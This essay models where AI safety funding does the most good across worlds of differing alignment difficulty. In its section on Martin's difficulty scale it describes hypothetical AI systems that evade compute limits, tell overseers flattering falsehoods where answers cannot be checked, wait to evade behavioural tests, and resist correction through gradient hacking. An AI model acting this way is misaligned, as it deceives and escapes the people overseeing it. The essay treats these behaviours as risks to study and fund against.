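# Concentrating AI safety funding on worlds of intermediate alignment difficulty

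## The argument and the scales of alignment difficulty behind it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Companies, governments and charitable funders pay for research on it because a very capable system with the wrong aims could do severe and perhaps irreversible damage. Nobody knows how hard the problem is. Some researchers expect today's training methods to work on far more capable systems with little trouble, while others doubt that any method will be ready in time.

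Funders have to spend before the dispute over how difficult alignment is has been settled. Some funders and researchers have concluded that safety spending should be planned for worlds of intermediate difficulty. Their argument has four steps.

1. The difficulty of alignment is unknown when the funder has to choose.
2. If alignment is easy, the work that others will do anyway is enough, and AI systems turn out aligned with or without the grant.
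3. If alignment is too hard to solve in time, alignment research fails, again with or without the grant.
4. So whatever the grant does for alignment, it does mostly in the worlds between, and the funder should choose grants with those worlds in mind.

A campaign volunteer with one free weekend thinks the same way about where to knock on doors. She won't change the result in a district that her party will win or lose by thirty points.

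The AI company Anthropic has applied this reasoning to its own research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes intermediate scenarios as the ones where safety research is "most likely to have an outsized impact", though the company also does work meant for easier and harder cases. Jeffrey Ladish (2023), in *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, made a similar proposal, that alignment strategy should give extra weight to futures in which humanity survives. These include futures that would go well without anyone's help, where a grant achieves as little as it does in hopeless ones. The argument for focusing on intermediate difficulty instead concerns futures whose outcome a grant could still change.

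The claim that things turn out well at the easy end covers only misalignment. In Anthropic's optimistic scenarios, people can still misuse AI, and automation and shifts of power between states can still do harm. Sammy Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, points out that the danger from people misusing an aligned system does not depend on how hard it was to align, so misuse matters relatively more when alignment is easier. Similarly, the claim about the hard end covers only research into making AI safe. Funding efforts to slow or stop AI development might still achieve something if that research fails.

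### Worlds, default effort and marginal value

A "world" here is one way things might be, consistent with what the funder knows. Only one world is actual, but the funder does not know which and assigns a probability to each. For this argument, the worlds differ mainly in how difficult alignment is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the third essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, separates what people are uncertain about from what they can change. The "problem profile" is the set of facts fixed by nature, such as which kinds of training lead a system to scheme (to feign good behaviour while pursuing other aims) and how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI's reasoning readable. The "competence profile" is how well civilisation responds. The overall chance of avoiding failure is the average chance of coping with each possible problem profile,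 weighted by that profile's probability. A grant can change only the competence profile. Carlsmith also warns that a single scale from easy to hard leaves out differences between problem profiles. Investing heavily in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might work against one problem profile and do little against another.

Default effort is the safety work that companies, governments and other funders will do regardless of what this funder does. It is well above zero, since developers already train their models on human feedback, partly to make them more useful and easier to sell. A method can therefore matter a great deal for safety and still be a poor use of a grant, because someone else will pay for it. Martin attributes a version of this point to Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic: the methods to promote are those beyond the "present margin of safety research",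 which would otherwise go undone and which reduce the risk in at least some scenarios.

The marginal value of money is the expected good that the next unit does, given what everyone already spends. People often confuse it with the average. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a forum post estimating one researcher's contribution, started from a 10% chance that the whole field averts disaster in the scenarios where its work might matter, and divided that by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have, so one more researcher adds less than the average. The post's author added a correction. Another commenter doubted that anyone can work out how returns change as the field grows, since they might rise for a while because a whole organisation may manage what no single brilliant member could.

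Marginal value also differs from the size of the risk. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Elliott Thornley (2026) argues that the probability that counts is the probability that a particular action averts an AI catastrophe. This can be tiny however high p(doom), the probability of such a catastrophe, is. Thornley is responding to a common defence of safety work. In a Pascal's mugging, somebody asks for money in return for a minute chance of an enormous benefit, and defenders of AI safety say their case is different because p(doom) is not minute.

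A 50% chance of catastrophe does not show that the outcome can be influenced. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* makes this point about a different question, whether a civilisation that survives will flourish. One person who puts the chance at 50% may think that either outcome is a real possibility, while another may think that the outcome is nearly settled but not know in which direction. In the second person's view, there is much less for anyone to change. Likewise, a funder who puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at 50% has not said how much probability they assign to worlds of intermediate difficulty.

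Worlds of intermediate difficulty form the "middle band", where adding to default effort has a real chance of changing the outcome. Default effort almost surely suffices in easier worlds, and no feasible alignment work would suffice in harder ones. *Senses of Alignment By Default* describes the middle case as a problem "hard enough that defaults fail but tractable enough that targeted interventions succeed".

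By this definition, the band may include a world that people would ordinarily call hard. *Continue working on hard alignment, don't give up* multiplies the probability that alignment is hard by the value attainable if it is, then compares the result with the same product for the easy case. Its author favors the hard case, judging it probable enough and having a plan that seems workable there. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute the probability or the plan, because the label "hard" doesn't settle whether the case is worth working on.

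### Three scales

Anthropic roughly divides the spectrum of alignment difficulty, which runs from very easy to impossible, into three parts. In the optimistic scenarios, the methods of early 2023, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and constitutional AI, are already largely sufficient. RLHF trains a model toward the answers that human raters prefer, while in constitutional AI much of the feedback comes from an AI model applying written principles. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, and people can prevent it only with a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, or dictate its values, so they must not build one.

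The intermediate range is wide. At its "medium-easy" edge, Anthropic expects much progress from refining techniques like constitutional AI. At its "medium-hard" edge, the best hope is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. It may be hard to learn early which scenario is real, because the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

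Martin's scale has ten levels, and each corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI (systems powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation). The later techniques mostly include and build on the earlier ones.

| Level | Technique that suffices | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment by default | Systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions, even at superhuman ability |
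| 2 | RLHF | People give careful feedback across a wide range of situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | AI feedback covers the edge cases that human feedback misses |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | Overseers use AI help to supervise work that unaided people could not judge |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | Models aligned by the earlier methods help to invent better oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Overseers detect and penalise internal signs of deception |
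| 7 | Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Researchers provoke misbehaviour in contained systems to learn how it arises |
| 8 | Theoretical research | Researchers understand in advance how a system will generalise, because experiments are unsafe or come too late |
| 9 | A new paradigm | Developers abandon deep learning |
| 10 | None | Aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

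The 2024 revision, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, sorts the levels into easy (1–3), medium (4–7) and hard (8–10). The groups differ in how far good behaviour under observation can be trusted as evidence of alignment.

At levels 1–3 it is fairly good evidence. Systems go wrong visibly, by learning a crude stand-in for what people want. The revision's example is an automated AI researcher that tried to get around limits on its computing time and to download unauthorised software libraries. Its objective rewarded finished research and contained no limit on resources. The system did not hide its actions, and its overseers caught it. Ordinary debugging works at these levels if developers do it consistently and progress is slow enough for them to keep up.

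At levels 4–7, a system may behave well because it can predict when somebody will check. The revision gives the example of an assistant called Helper, which is scrupulously accurate wherever its trainers can verify an answer. But when asked whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, it gives the false answer its overseer would like to hear, because nobody can check until much later. A level 6 system has a long-term goal of its own and passes up small gains while it waits for a safe opportunity. Behavioural tests therefore do not expose it, and overseers need some view of its internal reasoning. At level 7, the system also resists correction through gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own performance during training so that the training process does not change its goal.

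At levels 8–10, the behavior of weaker systems no longer predicts the behavior of stronger ones. A method may work on every model up to human level and then fail on the next, with no chance to try again. Martin, following the researcher Nate Soares, calls the sudden jump in ability behind this failure a "sharp left turn".

The essay *Different senses of alignment by default* divides the ground by how much society must do beyond business as usual. It dates from late 2025 or after, since it refers to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy by its newer name, Coefficient Giving. LessWrong, the forum that received it, rejected it automatically under a rule against text that a language model has written or edited. Its value therefore lies in the distinctions it draws, which are useful ones. There are five positions:

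- **Strong alignment by default.** Advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it, and misaligned superintelligence may not even be possible. Policy aimed at alignment is unnecessary.
- **Semi-weak alignment by default.** Misalignment is possible, but companies' ordinary commercial incentives keep dangerous systems off the market. Light rules on transparency are enough, if they are necessary at all.
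- **Weak alignment by default.** Markets alone may fall short, but normal levels of concern among employees, existing social norms and routine policy responses make up the difference. Moderate regulation suffices.
- **Tractable alignment.** All of those defaults fail, but targeted research, plausible new policy and more than usual care inside the companies can prevent catastrophe.
- **Intractable alignment.** Catastrophe is likely unless governments radically curtail the development of more capable AI.

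The same essay introduces the term "affectable worlds" for scenarios in which human choices have the greatest marginal effect on the outcome, and identifies them with tractable alignment. Its author puts the probability that alignment is tractable a little below 50% but still centres planning on that case. The author also interprets most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants as bets that matter most if alignment is tractable, which is a plausible reading from someone outside the funder.

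### Techniques, effort and policy

The three scales share the terms easy, medium and hard, but the boundaries between these categories differ. Constitutional AI is in Martin's easy group, while Anthropic puts worlds where the technique still needs a lot of refinement at the easier end of its intermediate scenarios. Anthropic's pessimistic scenarios, in which safety is essentially unsolvable, fit level 10 of Martin's scale. Martin's hard group also includes levels 8 and 9, where a solution exists but would require theory that nobody has or a replacement for deep learning.

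The scales differ more fundamentally in what they measure. Martin's levels rank techniques in order but don't show how far apart they are. He suspects there are big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, and he allows that interpretability could take less work than scalable oversight even though interpretability ranks higher. A funder therefore can't tell from a level's number what reaching it would cost.

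Olah's diagram, which prompted Martin's scale, comes closer to measuring effort. It runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. (P versus NP is the question whether every problem whose answer a computer can check quickly is also one that it can solve quickly.) *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a 2026 essay, tries to estimate the person-years behind these marks, relying mostly on AI models for the estimates. It puts steam engine safety at about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo at around 3.5 million. For P versus NP it guesses a total of 6,000 to 60,000, roughly the range for steam engine safety, although the diagram places P versus NP far beyond Apollo. The figures are rough, but Apollo's is larger than the other two by about two orders of magnitude, so it would probably still be larger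 even if the estimates were far off. The diagram therefore ranks problems by the amount of work up to Apollo, and beyond that by how much they depend on the kind of new idea that money and staff cannot reliably produce. This matters to funders because a very large problem can use a very large budget, but money may not help at all with a problem that needs one insight from a handful of qualified people.

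The five positions measure the policy needed, which can differ from the technical difficulty. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, writes that if developers only have to train away misbehaviour that they can easily detect, the problem is at the trivial or steam engine mark, and he does not expect them to fail. He thinks that harder worlds remain quite possible. A reply to him, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that people would probably die even so, because even this much is beyond governments and AI developers unless they start taking the risk of extinction more seriously. If the reply is right, default effort fails even in a technically easy world at level 2 or 3, and that world belongs in the middle band because money that made developers more careful could change the outcome. Conversely, a world where alignment requires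 level 6 techniques lies at the easy end if the leading companies develop and use them unprompted, because a funder then has little to add.

Below, "alignment difficulty" means the amount and kind of work people must do before they can build very capable AI without a catastrophe from misaligned systems. It doesn't include default effort, which is how much of that work will happen anyway. The middle band depends on both difficulty and default effort, so it can move when companies do more or less of the work, even if the underlying problem stays the same.

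Developers also have some influence over alignment difficulty, because they choose which design to build, though not how hard that design is to align. The 2024 revision of Martin's scale breaks difficulty down into the design of the AI system, the tasks it must perform to lower the overall risk, and the amount and complexity of feedback it needs to perform them as intended. For example, Constitutional AI might be enough to align a language model but fail for an equally capable agent trained purely by reinforcement.

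### Two claims in one argument

People use the four steps to support two conclusions. The first is that a funder who has already set aside money for AI safety should prefer projects that help in the middle band. The second is that AI safety deserves more of a donor's budget than an unrelated cause such as global health or animal welfare, because safety money can do so much in the middle band. Some people also infer the reverse of the second conclusion, that a narrow middle band is a reason to give elsewhere.

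A made-up example shows why the two need separate treatment. Suppose that, for the same money, project A lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points in middle-band worlds, project B lowers it by one, and neither does anything in other worlds. A is twice as good as B whether the funder thinks the middle band is 50% or 5% likely, because that probability multiplies the benefits of both projects. A funder choosing between them may as well plan as if the middle band were actual. Now compare project A with malaria nets, which protect children however difficult alignment turns out to be, at least until any catastrophe arrives. Lowering the probability from 50% to 5% cuts A's expected benefit to a tenth but changes that of the nets little. The probability of the middle band may therefore decide which is the better use of money, and a donor who plans as if the band were actual ignores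 it.

Even the choice between A and B is this simple only if neither project has effects outside the band. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* raises the possibility that, in a world where RLHF is not enough, better RLHF would make systems more capable and hide their faults. Such a project could do good in some worlds and harm in others, so its ranking would again depend on how likely each world is.

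To choose between causes, a donor also has to know what the alternatives would achieve. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected that the post's very large figures were absolute values, which should not decide between alignment and causes such as biosecurity or AI policy. The post's author agreed, having compared alignment work mainly with an ordinary academic career. A donor could accept all four steps and use them to pick safety grants, but still give most of the money to another cause, such as malaria nets.

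## How the value of an extra dollar depends on difficulty

The four-step argument doesn't quantify how much less a grant achieves in an easy or nearly hopeless world than in an intermediate one, or how much that difference matters to a funder who doesn't know which world they are in. A few simple models can quantify both, but nobody has fitted them to data on alignment research, so they are mainly useful for finding out which beliefs a funder must hold for the argument to work.

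### A threshold at an unknown distance

Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the basic model in 2014 in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In this model, people solve a problem completely once they have spent a threshold amount of resources, D, and have nothing until then. This roughly describes proving a theorem, but not giving a laptop to every child, because planners can estimate the cost of the laptops fairly well and the first million are useful without the rest.

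A funder who knew D would only have to check whether the grant takes total spending past it. But for research problems, people often don't know D even to within an order of magnitude. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt counts a funder as this uncertain if there is no amount X for which they put more than 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X.

Somebody that uncertain has little reason to think 100 to 200 person-years likelier than 1,000 to 2,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, from a lower bound x, where a solution first becomes plausible, to an upper bound y. On a logarithmic axis this is a flat box of width w = ln(y/x). The chance that z resources are enough is the share of the box to the left of z:

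chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of the total crosses an equal stretch of the box, so it adds an equal chance of success, (ln 2)/w. The derivative with respect to z is what one more unit of money adds:

added chance from one more unit = 1/(z·w)

An extra unit of spending is worth less when people have already spent a lot (large z) or when the funder is very unsure how hard the problem is (large w). For a funder who passes the 30% test, y is at least about 2,150 times x, so doubling all the work ever done on a problem adds at most about nine percentage points to the chance of solving it.

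The box approximates a smooth hump. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, it is never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The approximation works badly when people know something about the structure of the problem. For example, nobody could have developed a Covid vaccine and delivered it to billions of people for $2 million, so doubling a budget of $1 million would have added almost nothing.

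Failure so far is also evidence about difficulty. If people have spent z without finding a solution, and would have recognised one, D must be greater than z. Ruling out the lower values means the next unit of spending adds 1/(z·ln(y/z)) to the probability of success, somewhat more than before. But it is doubtful that people would recognise a solution to alignment. In Anthropic's most pessimistic scenarios, systems may look aligned until they are very powerful, so people could mistake an inadequate method for a solution.

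The box also assumes that some amount of work would be enough. One reader of the article asked how long to practise a levitation spell from the Harry Potter books before it starts to work. The reply was that if a problem has probability q of being solvable at all, work on it is worth q times what it would be worth if the problem were certain to be solvable. For alignment, q is the probability that the actual world isn't at the hard end. A funder who assigns a 30% probability to the hard end therefore multiplies the value of alignment work by 0.7, a smaller reduction than debates about hopelessness might suggest.

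But q should fall as attempts fail. Another reader imagined an engineer who thinks there is a 25% chance that some bridge design can meet a harsh set of constraints. If the engineer searches two-thirds of the possible designs without finding one that works, Bayes' rule lowers the 25% to 10%.

### Getting there sooner, or in time

Most solutions stay useful for years, and somebody would usually find them eventually without a particular grant. In a companion article, Cotton-Barratt therefore measures a grant by how much sooner it brings the solution. If the world spends R dollars on the problem in the year the solution arrives, one extra dollar today brings it forward by 1/R of a year. The gain is B/R, where B is the benefit of having the solution for a year.

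Nobody knows which year that will be, so he averages over the box and assumes that spending grows at a steady rate. The growth rate cancels out, because fast growth brings the solution sooner but also makes one dollar a smaller part of that year's effort. The result is approximately

benefit per dollar = q·B / (R·ln(y/z))

where R now stands for current annual spending, z for total spending so far, and q for the chance that a solution comes before the total reaches y.

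Cotton-Barratt uses nuclear fusion as an example. He guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is today. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 per dollar. If that 50% chance required 10,000 times today's total instead, the expected benefit would fall only to about $11 per dollar, while a tenfold error in the annual value of a solution would change it tenfold. He concludes that tractability, or how readily a problem yields to effort, may matter less than the size of the problem or the amount others spend on it, provided that a solution is possible and might turn out to be easy.

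Fusion has no deadline, and a working reactor in 2061 would be nearly as good as one in 2060. A method for aligning superhuman systems may be worth little if it arrives a year after somebody has built one without it. Fin Moorhouse, in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, adapts the box to problems of this kind. Let E be the default effort up to the deadline and e the extra effort. The grant raises the total from E to E + e, so the chance of success by the deadline goes up by

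ln(1 + e/E) / ln(y/x)

If the extra effort is 1% of the default, it adds 0.22 percentage points to the chance of success when y is 100 times x, and 0.11 when y is 10,000 times x. Justifying the higher figure takes more knowledge about alignment than most people have, because a range that spans a factor of 100 puts half the probability within a single factor of ten.

Moorhouse worries about one argument for working on such problems. It holds that the world is on course to fail but one determined push would be enough, so nearly all the value of success depends on whether people join the push. Suppose default effort is 100 units, the push adds 1, and the best guess for the difficulty D is 100.5. Someone who treats that guess as certain will credit the push with the full value of solving the problem. If D is instead spread evenly on a log scale from 10 to 1,000, the push has a 0.22% chance of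 being decisive. Moorhouse doubts that people ever make the mistake this explicitly, but worries that some overestimate their chance of making the difference, particularly on big problems around AI. He recommends "moderate fatalism", the attitude that a person probably won't make the difference but that the small chance of doing so can still justify the effort.

Cotton-Barratt replied that point estimates can also understate the value of work. If the best guess for D is 200, someone who treats it as certain will conclude that the push is worthless, but with the same box it still has a 0.22% chance of being decisive. Moorhouse agreed. Treating a guess as certain can therefore make a funder too hopeful if the guess falls just beyond what others will do, and too gloomy if it doesn't.

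Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often changes when people solve it, rather than whether they do. The main exception is a problem with a fixed deadline, and even then the cutoff is less sharp if nobody knows the date. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first dangerous system appears during the last year before the solution would otherwise be ready, with every month equally likely. Finishing a month earlier raises the chance of being in time by about 0.8 percentage points. If the system is almost sure to appear decades before or after the solution, finishing a month earlier barely changes that chance. Extra work therefore matters most when the system and the solution are likely to arrive at around the same time, just as it matters most at intermediate difficulty.

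Both formulas take other people's spending as given. Cotton-Barratt assumes this for simplicity and notes that it can fail in either direction, because early work may attract money to a field or give others less reason to pay. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes a way it could fail for AI. Regulation works a bit like a thermostat, in that warning signs lead to more safety effort, though the response may be late and jerky. A grant that mainly removes warning signs may therefore cause others to do less. In Moorhouse's formula, e should be the change in total effort after everyone has responded, which could be well below the size of the grant.

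### An S-shaped curve

Inside the box, a 1% increase in effort adds the same chance of success everywhere. Outside, it adds nothing, so the middle band has sharp edges. Real chances probably tail off more gradually. Suppose that within a given world ln D follows a bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal. The chance of success is then an S-shaped function of the logarithm of effort:

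p = 1 / (1 + (M/E)^k)

Here M is the effort that would give even odds, and k is the slope, which measures how sharply success depends on effort. With k = 1, p is 10% when effort is a ninth of M and 90% when effort is nine times M. A 1% rise in effort adds

k·p·(1 − p) × 1%

to the chance of success. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.02 when p is 2% or 98%. Extra effort therefore does most when the outcome is evenly balanced.

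Forethought uses a curve of the same shape, which Carlo Leonardo Attubato proposed, to ask how much anyone can influence whether a surviving civilisation flourishes. In that model, p is the share of runs that would go well if history were rerun from today very many times, with differences too small to notice. This share is a fact about the world that the funder doesn't know, so the funder assigns a probability to each value it might take. In the model, a unit of effort changes the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount whatever the starting value of p, though this alone doesn't make log odds the right thing to maximise.

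### Three funders who all expect even odds

Here, "survival" means that the world avoids a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Three funders, Ruth, Omar and Ines, each put the chance of survival at 50%. Each is considering a grant that would raise total alignment effort by 1%, and they agree that k = 1. They disagree about which worlds the 50% comes from.

| Funder | Easy world (p = 98%) | Middle world (p = 50%) | Hard world (p = 2%) | Overall chance of survival | Gain from 1% more effort |
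|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 points |
| Omar | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 0.112 points |
| Ines | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.02 points |

The middle world contributes 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1 points, to Omar's gain. The easy and hard worlds each contribute 0.3 × 0.0196, or about 0.006 points. So the middle world supplies about 90% of the gain, although Omar gives it a probability of only 40%. The advice to plan around middle worlds is sound for him, because he loses little by ignoring the others when he compares grants for alignment research.

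Ines expects the same overall risk as Ruth, but the grant is worth only about a thirteenth as much to her. The overall chance of catastrophe therefore doesn't fix the value of a grant. A funder has to know how the probability is spread over worlds. Forethought gives an exact formula for this:

average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − variance of p

where m is the average of p, which is the overall chance of survival. All three funders have m = 0.5, so they all start from 0.25. The variance is zero for Ruth, 0.138 for Omar and 0.230 for Ines. When m is held at 50%, any spread in p lowers the expected gain, and it falls to nothing if p can only be zero or one.

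The more extreme the ends are, the smaller Ines's gain is. If p is 90% in the easy world and 10% in the hard one, her gain rises to 0.09 points, and about 65% of Omar's gain comes from the middle. If the ends are at 99.9% and 0.1%, Ines's gain is about 0.001 points, or 1/250 of Ruth's. People's views about alignment are rarely precise enough to distinguish 2% from 0.1%, but for someone like Ines that difference changes the value of a grant about twentyfold. It barely affects Omar, whose gain comes mostly from the middle in either case.

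Forethought estimates that allowing for uncertainty about p lowers the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. This is closer to Omar's position, where the effect is 55% lower than in Ruth's, than to Ines's. Moorhouse, who wrote the article's text, is surprised that the penalty is so small even for distributions in which the outcome looks almost settled. He also guesses that the penalty is smaller for survival than for flourishing, because people have more evidence about survival. For example, near misses with nuclear weapons rule out worlds where survival was guaranteed.

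### A 1% increase is not a fixed sum

The three funders compare grants that raise total effort by 1% in every world. A real grant is a sum of money, which can be a large share of the default effort in one world and a tiny share in another. Dividing k·p(1 − p) by E gives the effect of one more dollar.

If default effort is the same in all worlds and only the difficulty varies, a dollar still does the most where p is 50%. But if the difficulty is the same and default effort varies, the formula with k = 1 becomes M/(E + M)², which is largest when E is close to zero. In that case the first dollar is worth the most, even though p is at its lowest.

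The two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose that in a middle world the chance of survival is 50% and others spend $10 billion on alignment before the deadline, while in a hard world the chance is 2% and others spend only $100 million. A grant of $10 million adds 0.025 percentage points to the chance of survival in the middle world. In the hard world it raises total effort by a tenth and adds about 0.2 points, eight times as much. A funder who chose the middle world because its odds are even would therefore be making a mistake.

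Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, rely on the same effect. In a slow takeoff, AI takes years or decades to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Society would have time to become alarmed and might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. In a fast takeoff, lasting months or less, most of that work would never happen. They recommend aiming today's safety research at fast takeoffs, where each piece of work is a larger part of the total. A reader asked in 2017 whether this depends on where each scenario lies on an S-curve, and the reply was that it does, modestly. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, extra work probably does more toward the left of the curve than in the middle.

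So the worlds that deserve a funder's attention are those where p(1 − p)/E is largest. These may be somewhat harder than the worlds with even odds if others do less in harder worlds.

### Partial progress and an unknown slope

Alignment may come in degrees. Half-finished research could still make a dangerous system a little safer, and nobody may ever be able to say that the problem is solved. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) uses a model without a threshold. With no spending, the risk of extinction is δ₀. Spending lowers it smoothly toward a floor of (1 − φ)δ₀, where φ is the share of the risk that money can remove. Each dollar does less good than the one before.

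In this model, an extra dollar still has little value in very easy or very hard worlds. If δ₀ is close to zero, there is hardly any risk to remove, and if φ is close to zero, the risk may be large but spending hardly reduces it. The value of the first dollar depends on the product of δ₀, φ and the effectiveness of spending, so it is highest where the risk is substantial and spending can remove much of it.

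Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He values an American life at about $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. On those figures, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Optimal spending falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and to zero if only a tenth is. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, its removable share and other quantities. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33% of runs. These percentages depend on ranges that Jones chose, and they describe what a whole society should spend, not what one funder should add. Still, even in a model with no threshold, safety spending isn't worthwhile in many worlds, so the argument for the middle band doesn't depend on alignment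 being all-or-nothing.

In the threshold model, the value of each further dollar still falls as 1/z if partial progress counts. Cotton-Barratt suggests that roughly logarithmic returns are also a reasonable first guess for whole fields of research, where many people make small contributions to many questions. But partial progress does change what success means. A commenter on Forethought's article objected that possible futures form many steps, from a stagnant population on Earth to the settlement of many galaxies, and that one smooth curve conceals them. A funder who takes this seriously could estimate a separate p for each step, but would have many more numbers to guess.

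The slope k is a greater weakness, because nobody has measured it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes a similar complaint about the productivity of safety research, meaning how much a given amount of research lowers the risk. In his model, a regulator promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In his main scenario, the most capable system would exceed the ceiling about 57 times over without safety research, so researchers have to halve the risk 5.8 times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, and so can keep both promises only if research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. His assumption comes from the judgments of a forecasting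 group, the AI Futures Project.

The threshold model can already account for unknown productivity of this sort. If research is half as productive as expected, D is twice as large, and a wider box covers that possibility. An unknown k is a separate problem. If k is the same in every world, it scales the gains of Ruth, Omar and Ines equally and leaves their order unchanged. But k may be lowest where p is closest to 50%, because survival there might depend on a few leaders' choices or on luck, with research having little influence. If k is 0.1 in Omar's middle world and 1 in the others, his total gain falls from 0.112 to 0.022 points, and the middle world accounts for less than half of it.

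A story from Thornley shows the extreme case. At the end of time, God will flip a coin that sends everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land on heaven in return for your wallet. The outcome is balanced, with p at 50%, but the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin, so k is close to zero.

### How far tractability can vary

Thomas Kwa argued in 2022 that doubts about the difficulty of alignment usually lower the value of alignment funding by less than people assume, although they could in principle lower it by any amount. He defines tractability as the expected share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, and holds that it rarely varies more than 100-fold among the problems people seriously consider.

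Kwa's baseline is a problem that doubling the resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. He thinks that much of an increase would give humanity a much better than 10% chance at most things that are possible at all, including starting a colony on Mars. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but people seldom find such a problem that is also important and neglected.

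The models above support this. In the threshold model a doubling adds (ln 2)/w, so uncertainty alone would cut tractability tenfold only if the box widened from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10³⁰. On the S-curve with k = 1, a 1% rise in effort does less than a hundredth as much as at even odds only if p is below about 0.25% or above about 99.75%.

One reader asked Kwa whether he was assuming his conclusion, since logarithmic returns everywhere would make large differences between problems unlikely. The objection has some merit, because Kwa himself makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible in theory (such as teleportation), problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, and problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. The hard end of alignment consists largely of such cases, so we can't conclude from his limit that money does nearly as much good in hard worlds as in middle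 ones.

A funder who assigns a 10% probability to the world of intermediate difficulty, and is certain that effort makes no difference in any other, should value a grant at a tenth of what someone certain of the intermediate world would. To value it at a thousandth, the funder would have to assign that world a probability of only 0.1%. Few people who think carefully about alignment are that confident that effort can't change the outcome.

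### Averages that cannot be multiplied

Many funders compare problems by multiplying estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness. When they are unsure of these factors, averaging each one over all the worlds they consider possible and then multiplying the averages is valid only if the factors vary independently.

Moorhouse gives an example with two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but the chance of solving it within an hour is below 0.1%. The other pays $1 and is trivially easy. Somebody flips a coin to choose a puzzle and offers you an hour to solve it, without telling you which one it is. The offer is worth less than $1. Multiplying the average prize ($500.50) by your average chance of solving the puzzle (about 50%) wrongly gives around $250, because it ignores the fact that the larger prize comes with the much smaller chance.

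Ines is in much the same position. In her hard world, 98% of the problem remains, but 1% more effort removes only 0.02% of what remains. In her easy world, the same effort removes 0.98% of what remains, but that is only 2% of the problem. Averaged over the two worlds, half of the problem remains and the extra effort removes 0.5% of what remains. Multiplying these averages gives 0.25 points, which is Ruth's answer but nearly 13 times too high for Ines. The variance in Forethought's formula is exactly the amount of this overestimate.

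The same issue affects the smooth model. Jones varies the risk and its removable share independently, so in his main simulations the average removable risk is 0.5%, half the average risk of 1%. But the most dangerous AI systems may also be the hardest to make safer. If the removable share falls steadily from 100% to zero as the risk rises from zero to 2%, the average removable risk is 0.33%.

The value of success can also differ between worlds. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that people who compare early and late arrival of powerful AI have neglected how good the future would be in each case after they had reduced the risk of a takeover. A funder should therefore multiply each world's probability by the added chance of survival there and by the value of surviving there, then add up the results. If survival in Omar's middle and hard worlds is worth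 half as much as in the easy one, the middle world still supplies about 85% of the value of his grant.

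## Where the middle band lies now

The middle band depends on default effort as well as difficulty, so it shifts toward harder worlds when companies, governments and other funders do more. As a rough estimate, an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1 gives a chance of survival between 10% and 90% when M, the effort that would give even odds, is between a ninth of default effort and nine times default effort. The band therefore covers values of M from about 11 to 900 if others do 100 units of work, and from about 33 to 2,700 if they do 300.

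Suppose M is 20 in a fairly easy world and 2,000 in a fairly hard one. When others do 100 units, an extra unit adds 0.14 percentage points to the chance of survival in the easier world and 0.045 in the harder one. When others do 300 units, an extra unit adds 0.02 points in the easier world and 0.038 in the harder one. A funder who chose projects for the easier world when the field was small, and never checked what others had started doing, would now be backing the wrong projects.

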